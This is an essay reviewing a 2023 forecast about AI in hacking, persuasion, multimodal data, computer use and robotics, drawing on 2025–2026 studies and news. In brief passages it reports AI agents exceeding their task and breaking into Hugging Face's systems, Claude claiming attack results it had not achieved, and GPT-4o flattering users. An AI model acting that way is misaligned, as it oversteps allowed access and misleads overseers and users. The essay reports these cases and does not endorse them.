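Zero Energy was easier than a well-run real network in some respects. It had automatic protection software but no security team to respond to alarms. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' own protections, and a configuration mistake gave the models better access at the start than AISI had intended. But the network lacked the old, forgotten equipment and careless users that attackers often depend on.

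In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none at the hardest level and did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

Astra went further in OpenAI's own tests, where it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. Experts led those tests, so Astra may have had more guidance than it got from Irregular. On September 1, 2026, it became the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and AISI later said that its Zero Energy results supported the rating. Astra's failures at the hardest level of Irregular's tests leave some doubt, but Steinhardt's prediction about skill has probably come true more than three years early.

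### Finding flaws in order to fix them

The 2023 post discussed hacking only as a form of misuse, but companies can also use models to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own programs before attackers find them. Defenders have an advantage because a single fix protects everyone who installs it.

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. Teams had to build fully autonomous systems that used language models to find and repair flaws in real open-source software, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition. The organizers planted 63 flaws for the final. Together, the seven teams' systems found 54 (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and repaired 25%. The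 systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

Each task cost about $152, while companies pay outside researchers from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw. The totals combine seven systems, so any one of them would have missed more. The method also worked outside the contest, where the teams had found another 83 flaws in important open-source software by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

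A much larger effort began in April 2026, when *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) described a general-purpose model that was unusually good at computer security. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to about 50 partners that build or maintain critical software, in a program called Project Glasswing. Within weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

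Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 6,202 serious flaws. By late May, human reviewers, most of them from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Most automated tools for finding flaws raise far more false alarms.

Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that almost none of the flaws it had found had been fixed and that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic withheld them on the grounds that publishing a flaw before people have installed the fix helps attackers.

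Five months into the program, the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's public list of findings with Anthropic's claim that 421 of them had been fixed. The list contained 82 entries from the main public catalogue of flaws and 77 from a second one, for a total of at most 159. Some developers fix flaws without announcing them, which may explain part of the difference, but VulnCheck also suspected that nobody had checked the list carefully.

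These objections cast more doubt on Anthropic's account of how much Glasswing has fixed than on its account of the model. Epoch AI collected about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, mostly from outside Anthropic, and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. Schneier's claim was about finding flaws, where the model's lead is less certain.

### Why patches arrive slowly

By late May, developers had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws in open-source software that Anthropic had reported to them. The program was still young, and developers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But many open-source developers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

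Writing the patch is a small part of fixing a flaw. In DARPA's contest, the systems submitted a patch in 45 minutes on average, while a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took about two weeks to fix, roughly 450 times as long. The ratio is rough because the flaws were different, but most of those two weeks probably went on confirming the flaw, waiting for someone to have time, and checking that the patch broke nothing else. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security tool used a weaker public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

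After a patch is released, every user still has to install it, and attackers can study it to learn about the flaw. Better models make attacks faster but do little to help a hospital schedule an update sooner. David Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because automatic defenses are not yet mature.

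In October 2026, defenders responded in time to two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, but it took an emergency effort by some of the world's largest sites. Security researchers had found the flaws during audits with OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web. Word got out early, and TechTarget reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days later, the only successful attacks SC Media UK could report were on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left open.

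### Keeping the strongest models from attackers

Steinhardt wrote about what the owner of GPT-2030 could do with it, and so far model owners have tried to keep attackers from using their models. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits as a main reason for restricting it. They worried most about its ability to combine several smaller exploits into a complete attack. In May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone.

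OpenAI decided in September that its safeguards were good enough to release Astra. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. The public version refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined attacker can try many times, so an 8.5% failure rate would be far too high if refusals were the only protection. OpenAI also uses separate programs to detect misuse and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts.

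Restrictions of this kind mainly delay wider access to these capabilities. Anthropic expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, and nobody can restrict access to a model once its developer publishes the weights. The delay is useful if defenders spend it fixing flaws, so the slow pace of patching matters a great deal. As Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it said it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes to users.

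### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. The company estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making only a few key decisions. Few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed results it had not achieved. This was the first well-documented case of an attack run mostly by AI. It took little human effort, as Steinhardt predicted, but a human team could also have attacked 30 targets.

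In July 2026, OpenAI agents went beyond their task in a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined automated hacking tools, originally made for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The agency found that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more thorough than attacks made without such tools. But none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and ordinary security practices would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

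Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that experts did not yet see a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in its core in a single month. Attackers evidently did not need the new flaws, because so many organizations had left old ones open.

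According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about eight times the spring's daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has published a count, and some of the increase could have other causes.

The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most popular of the automated tools. According to Newsweek, the FBI added on December 5 that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. A month earlier, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicted AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

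By number of targets, these attacks have begun to resemble the ones Steinhardt described. They are much less sophisticated, because the people behind them mostly use weaker models than the ones that broke into Zero Energy. Their tools also make a lot of noise, in the NCSC's words, so defenders can easily detect them. Stronger models may not fix this quickly. In Irregular's tests of avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and its predecessor 51%, although Astra was far better at almost everything else. (A quiet campaign with a stronger model might also be missing from the reports, since victims can only report attacks they notice.)

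After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told all organizations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that their risks had changed. Attackers would need a model capable of those results to carry out the mass attacks forecast in 2023, and the cost of $168 a run would not stop them.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Steinhardt derived his forecast for hacking from progress in coding, but progress in mathematics turned out to matter too. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

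Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are not affected either.

Weaknesses in a cryptographic algorithm are harder to defend against than a flaw in one program, because thousands of programs and devices can use the same algorithm and each has to switch to a new one. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the weaknesses before almost anyone else, don't expect to finish switching until the first half of 2027. Switching also cannot protect encrypted data that someone has already copied and may be able to read later.

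## Persuasion and manipulation

Besides hacking, the main misuse that worried Steinhardt was manipulation. If GPT-2030 talked with a million people at once, it would gain a million hours (114 years) of experience every hour, more than a person gets in a lifetime. Con artists get good at tricking people by practicing on hundreds of victims, and the model could practice on several orders of magnitude more. He thought it could become very good at manipulating users one on one, or at writing news articles that sway public opinion.

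This argument claims that models will be more persuasive than people and that they will learn this ability from their users. Experiments up to 2026 support the first claim, at least for text conversations, but mostly suggest that the ability has a different cause.

### Contests between models and people

As late as December 2025, the evidence suggested that language models and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier comparisons and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is negligible. The results varied widely, mostly depending on the model, the design of the conversation and the subject.

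*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, education, political affiliation and similar details. Participants had 81% higher odds (uncertainty range 26% to 161%) of agreeing more with their opponent after debating a GPT-4 that had these details than after debating a person who did not. Without the details, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than people.

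The paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the details than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for success and quiz takers for correct answers, since people may try harder when they have money at stake. Each persuader argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9%. The gap was wider when the persuader argued for a wrong answer, with quiz takers following Claude 46% of the time and humans 35%. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of questions right, compared with 55% for quiz takers on questions where Claude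 argued for the wrong answer.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly a point with each question after that. Quiz takers seem to have trusted it less after catching it arguing for a wrong answer. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not significantly beat the human persuaders overall.

The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI models with much more skilled human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with that of a control group who chatted about a non-political topic. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinion by about 13 points on average.

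| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the last row, they also studied the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. That row compares them only with the AI in the same follow-up study, while the other rows use an average over several studies. Of the 275 people tested in the first two studies, none had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

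Steinhardt's claim about ability has therefore come true for text conversations between strangers, more than three years early. Experienced salespeople or politicians might do better than these opponents, and messages from friends have advantages over messages from strangers.

### Speed and the number of claims

The debaters took 95 seconds to write each 54-word reply, or about 34 words a minute, which is less than a tenth of Steinhardt's figure for human thinking speed. The AI wrote 294 words and began almost immediately. When Hackenburg and colleagues matched the AI's message length and response time to the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

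This may help explain why Salvi and colleagues found no clear advantage for GPT-4 without personal details, since they told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. It also suggests that if a model wrote 125 times as fast as people think, the extra speed would be of little use in a single conversation, because a person needs about a minute to read 294 words.

The AI used its speed to make more factual claims, with about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and 12 when restricted. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation across 13 groups, so it can't show whether each claim persuades a little or whether a long list makes the case look strong.

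An earlier and much larger set of experiments tested what makes some models more persuasive than others. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The table gives the average gain from each change, in points on the same 0 to 100 scale.

| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
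| Ten times the training computation | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A reward model that picks the best reply, on open models | 2.3 |
| The same method on leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

Post-training is the training a developer does after the model has learned to predict text. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than twice the 1.6 points gained from a tenfold increase in computation. The largest model in the study, Grok 3, took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At the same rate of gain, the 10²⁸ FLOP projected for GPT-2030 would add only about 2 points. Even this is doubtful, because scale had no reliable effect among the models that companies had post-trained in their own ways.

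Personal information added little to persuasion, despite widespread worry about messages tailored to each voter. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear gain from interaction, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

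More persuasive models were often less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, about twice the average. The false claims themselves don't seem to have helped, since telling a model to invent evidence made it less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors are probably a side effect of making so many claims.

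Participants in the 2026 study were bad at noticing false claims. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

### Whether practice makes a model persuasive

The 2025 experiments also came close to testing Steinhardt's idea about practice. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At nine minutes each, those conversations total about 8,400 hours, or nearly a year of nonstop talking. Another model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the largest predicted effect.

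Two rows of the table above come from this method. Training a model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations gave no significant gain. The reward model only chose among replies another model had already written, so a method that changed the writing model itself might achieve more. GPT-2030 could also collect over 100 times as much conversation in an hour. Still, a year of practice increased persuasiveness less than one ordinary update to GPT-4o did.

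The human results don't suggest large gains from practice either. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, far more than the hundreds Steinhardt imagined for a con artist, yet they did no better than the online workers who had won places through the tournament. Coaching improved the debaters by 1 point, which could be chance. (Most canvassers practice face to face, so some of their skill may not carry over to text.)

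The researchers also asked people for their opinions before and after each conversation, whereas a company that runs an assistant mostly sees whether users liked the answer and whether they came back.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the clearest real case of what a model can learn from that kind of feedback. After the company finished releasing it on April 25, ChatGPT began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

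In this update, OpenAI added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal, along with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and users in a small trial liked the new version, so the company released it. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

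The trial was very unlikely to reveal the fault, because it relied on much the same kind of approval that had helped cause the fault. Ratings may not reveal false arguments either. In the 2026 persuasion study, people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

But the episode only weakly supports the con artist analogy. Manipulation means moving the user toward someone else's goal, and nobody had given the model such a goal when it learned to flatter users by agreeing with them. A thumbs-up also doesn't show whether the user changed their mind. OpenAI had combined several changes in the update, including new uses of memory, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The update does show that mass feedback can teach a model bad habits that users enjoy. To learn manipulation this way, a model would need feedback on results, such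 as purchases or donations.

### Opinions and actions

A 13-point shift on a survey scale doesn't mean that 13% of people changed sides, and people who do change sides may not act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actions directly. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions, which required giving a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

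The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for a petition, but it raised signing by 16 points, the least of the eight strategies. A mixture of all the strategies raised it by 24. Conversations changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Studies that measure only opinion are therefore a poor guide to who will act.

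The results for donations were similar to those for petitions. In the last contest with human persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Signing a petition and giving away a few pence are small commitments, though, and nobody has shown effects of this size on major ones.

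Most of the effect on opinions fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the shift remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations was gone after four and a half months. One conversation shortly before an election could still matter, but lasting influence would probably require many.

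### Elections and influence operations

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* also found effects in four experiments, which covered the 2024 American presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure, and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Dialogues of three to five rounds changed candidate preferences and voting intentions by more than political advertising typically does, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. However, these results come from the survey answers of people who had agreed to take part.

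Campaigns have much more trouble getting people to talk to a chatbot. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, who went on to win easily, sent AI messages to 1.1 million voters, and just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). If one in eight of those conversations had changed a vote, which is a generous reading of the experiments, the messages would have changed about 1,250 votes, or one for every 880 people contacted.

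Other campaigns had similar response rates. One company said that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (Northeastern University, 2026) reports that ordinary political texts raise turnout only slightly, so the medium was already weak before campaigns added AI.

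Campaigns still used AI more and more. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a Democrat in West Virginia who was "personally pretty against AI" but had chatbots text voters before the November midterms. The bots also record what voters care about, and campaigns use this to shape later messages. This is a small version of the learning Steinhardt described, but what campaigns collect is data about voters. Nobody has shown that it makes the bots more persuasive. The companies' figures cover texts and replies, so they don't measure how many votes changed.

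Covert influence operations also reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. Such operations used to need many workers who could write convincingly, and models remove that need. Operators don't need the best models. In the 2025 experiments, the reward model made an open model with 8 billion weights as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. An operator can run a model that small on its own computers, where no AI company can refuse the request. Labels may offer little protection, since research has not found that marking messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. But operators still have to get past platforms' checks on accounts and get strangers to reply.

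General chatbots don't have this problem, because voters come to them. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported in October 2026 that some people were using AI to research their ballots and even choose candidates. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were turning to chatbots for election information, and that the chatbots got some voting facts wrong and recommended candidates.

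Consulting a chatbot doesn't necessarily change how people vote. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot based on the official guide to the state's 2024 ballot measures, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions and made them less overconfident, but it had no clear effect on how they voted or whether they reported voting. It was designed to inform, however. A company that wanted its assistant to favor one side would already have the audience that campaigns struggle to reach, and could talk to the same people every week.

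## New kinds of data, tools and robots

Steinhardt expected developers to train the models of 2030 on data that people can barely read, as well as text. His examples included molecular structures, network traffic, machine code, astronomical images and brain scans. He thought such a model might understand stars and genes much better than people do but still struggle with basic physical tasks.

His first reason was that companies would pay for a model that could explain a protein in words and then edit it, and should also pay for similar models of any data that matters to a large industry, including computer-aided design (CAD) files. His second was that developers were running short of text, while telescopes and gene sequencers produced huge amounts of other data. He estimated genomic data at about 0.1 exabytes (10¹⁷ bytes) a day.

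The second reason is weaker than it looks because nearly all sequencing data repeats what a model would already have seen. At one byte per DNA letter, a single day of sequencing would produce more than 600 times GPT-2030's projected 160 trillion training tokens. But sequencing machines read each genome dozens of times to catch errors, and any two people share about 99.9% of their DNA.

### How other data become tokens

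A neural network works on lists of numbers, and it looks up a learned list for each text token. A common way to handle a picture is to cut it into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and convert each square into a list of the same length as a token's. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 squares, which the model processes alongside the text.

DNA is easier to turn into tokens because it is already a sequence written in four letters. For a protein's shape, developers can train a second network to match each small region to the nearest entry in a fixed catalogue of shapes, then use the entry's number as the token. This loses some detail because the model can't distinguish between slightly different shapes that match the same entry.

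Some new kinds of data can be written as text. In October 2025, Google and Yale described a version of Gemma, Google's open language model, that they had trained further on data from individual cells. They wrote each cell as a list of gene names, with the most active gene first. The model predicted that the drug silmitasertib, combined with a low dose of interferon, would make certain tumor cells more visible to the immune system, and laboratory tests on human cells confirmed this. This is a small example of what Steinhardt had in mind, though Gemma is far from a flagship model.

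### General models and specialist models

Developers still train their flagship models on familiar kinds of data. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists web documents, text, code, images, audio and video as training data. Web documents include some protein and DNA sequences, but the list has no separate entry for genomes, telescope images, network traffic or brain scans.

Most of the progress with such data has come from specialist models. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 (2025) on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life, about a quarter of the number of text tokens used to train Qwen3. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 (2024) was trained on the sequences, shapes and functions of 2.8 billion proteins and designed a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. AlphaFold 3 (2024), from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts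 how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. AION-1 (2025), from the research group Polymathic AI, combines images, spectra and other measurements from more than 200 million observations of stars and galaxies.

Evo 2 is some evidence that a model can form its own concepts of such data. Nobody labeled the genes in its training data, but researchers who examined its internal activity found patterns that mark where the coding parts of genes begin and end. Biologists already had these concepts. Other patterns may correspond to something biologists have no name for, but those would be much harder to recognize.

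A general model can use a specialized one without having learned the same things. It can send AlphaFold 3 a protein sequence, get back a predicted structure and process the result like any other file. That is enough for many practical purposes. But the general model can't draw on what AlphaFold 3 has learned when choosing which protein to try, except by running it again, and the results don't change the general model's weights. For Steinhardt's forecast of an intuitive grasp to come true, the general model itself must be trained on the data.

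Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues tested whether mixing kinds of data in one model helps in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023), with more than 250 training runs on seven kinds of data, including speech, code and molecules. They report that two kinds of data compete for a model's capacity, but that each can also teach the model something useful about the other. The competition shrinks as the model and its training set grow. Their formula predicted that speech and text would start to help each other at around 30 billion weights, and a model of that size did beat separate models for each. But speech is mostly spoken text, so this is weak evidence that training on data about galaxies would help a model with genetic data.

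Of the items on Steinhardt's list, general models have come furthest with machine code. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, in which a model has to work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88% of the tasks on the first attempt, compared with 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can use software that translates machine code into readable instructions, so the score may partly reflect skill with tools. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, Astra scored 96% and its predecessor 83%.

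The gains in biology and chemistry were much smaller. Astra improved on its predecessor by 0.4 points on LifeSciBench, 1.9 on MedChemBench and 4.8 on GeneBench Pro. On Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work done through the command line, the score rose from 22% to 65%. These tests differ in difficulty, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that general models are becoming useful to scientists more by operating their software than by developing an intuition for their data. OpenAI also advertises Astra's ability to work directly in specialist programs.

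### Using a computer

Steinhardt expected models to use more tools because tools make them more valuable, and he cited the ChatGPT plugins of early 2023. The most general tool is an ordinary computer. *OSWorld*, a benchmark from April 2024, gives a model a task such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation. The model sees the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard, and a program checks the computer's final state.

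| Date | System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model at release | 12% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | 38% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86% |
| *April 2024* | *People (college students)* | *72%* |

Models passed the human baseline in the first half of 2026. The best agent in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, reached 90%.

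This is weaker evidence of human-level computer use than it seems. The students took a median of two minutes per task, and some probably struggled with programs they had never used. The benchmark's developers also rewrote most of the instructions in July 2025, after the students had taken the test. Epoch AI went through every task and found that about 15% need only typed commands, while in another 30% a model can replace much of the clicking with a short script. About 10% had serious errors, so 90% may be close to the highest score a model can get by doing the tasks correctly.

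The same research group, XLANG Lab, published a much harder successor in June. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim through an old web portal. The amounts are on messy receipts, the order details are spread across email and a bank account, and a message arrives halfway through that changes what the agent has to do. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 about 13%.

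To complete a task, an agent must pass all of its checks, which average 27 per task. Opus 4.8's average score on the checks was 54.8%, which implies about 43% on the tasks it failed to complete. It could click, type and write code well enough, but it forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while it worked and guessed when it should have asked.

Scores on the new benchmark are rising quickly too. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% of tasks completed, though with modified tasks and grading. GPT-6 Astra's published result of 72.6% is a partial score on the tasks that work without internet access, not the share of tasks it finished.

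### Seeing

Perception is the clearest remaining weak point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

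On Google DeepMind's "Humanity's First Exam", the five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a second score is the share of families in which a model answers every variant correctly on all four tries, which takes 16 right answers. The five models averaged 86% on this score, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

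If mistakes were spread evenly, a model with 97% accuracy would fully solve only 61% of families. The mistakes must therefore be concentrated in a small set of questions. The top models solved every question at least once in four tries, so they could answer even those questions, but not reliably.

More reasoning helped far less with images than with text, probably because the model converts the picture into tokens before it starts to reason. If the conversion loses a detail, such as the faint steam above a mug, more reasoning can't recover it. An agent with tools could enlarge part of the picture and look again, but the exam doesn't allow tools.

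The exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models from the spring had gotten wrong. The 73% also depends on how many of the questions involve pictures. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 questions, ranging from reading text to tracking objects. It was designed to establish, without regard to model performance, that people can solve its questions, and it also found consistent weaknesses in models.

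Models do better on images that developers have a commercial reason to care about. In ScreenSpot-Pro, a model must find the right button or icon in a screenshot of professional software. Astra scored 92.7%, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement at reading printed sheet music for string quartets was larger, from 0.19 to 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

All of this fits fairly well with Steinhardt's view of which skills models would master first. He wrote that by the time models matched people at tasks such as video recognition, they would probably be superhuman at many others, including mathematics, programming and hacking. Human sight is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while algebra is so recent that evolution has had almost no time to make people better at it.

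### Robots and the model Ferrari

Steinhardt was least confident about robots. Physical data costs far more to collect than digital data, and people are better adapted to physical work, so they are harder for models to match. He gave a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a scale-replica Ferrari on its own.

The data problem is as large as he suggested. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist said it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of robots and people handling objects, and that it was adding 10,000 hours a week. The 270,000 hours amount to 31 years of experience, while Qwen3 was trained on 137,000 human-years of text.

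Robot developers get around some of this by starting from a model already trained on pictures and language. Google DeepMind's RT-2, published a month after Steinhardt's forecast, rounds each part of a movement to one of 256 values and treats the value as a token, so the model outputs movements the same way it outputs words. In situations absent from its robot training, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier model without the same prior training. RT-2 was far larger, which may explain part of the gain. Still, this is better evidence than the speech experiment was that one kind of data can help with a very different one.

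Later robots do useful work for long stretches. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot model trained partly on its own successes and failures could fold laundry in real homes, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso on a professional machine. Learning from its own practice more than doubled its output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. None of these tasks requires as much precision as assembling a model car with many small parts.

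In Metaculus' long-running forecasting question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the AI must assemble a one-eighth scale Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from instructions written for people, using suitable robot hardware. It only needs to succeed once. In August 2025, the median forecast was July 2032, with a 25% probability of a date before December 2027. A March 2026 copy of the question on Longterm Wiki gives September 2032.

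Those dates are for an AI that meets several conditions, including passing a difficult Turing test, in which judges talk with it and try to tell it from a person. Interpolating between the quartiles of the August 2025 forecast gives roughly a 40% chance that one AI will meet all the conditions by the end of 2030. The chance of meeting the Ferrari condition alone is at least that high, so the same forecast suggests that Steinhardt's 40% is, if anything, a little low.

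A smaller group, of 19 forecasters, has considered a similar task in Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*. Their estimate in June 2026 was August 2030. The page lists two reasons to expect it sooner, which are that the parts are standardized and that Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind released new robot models in April. Its reason for delay is that the robot must handle several components at once with millimeter precision, as it must to build a model Ferrari.

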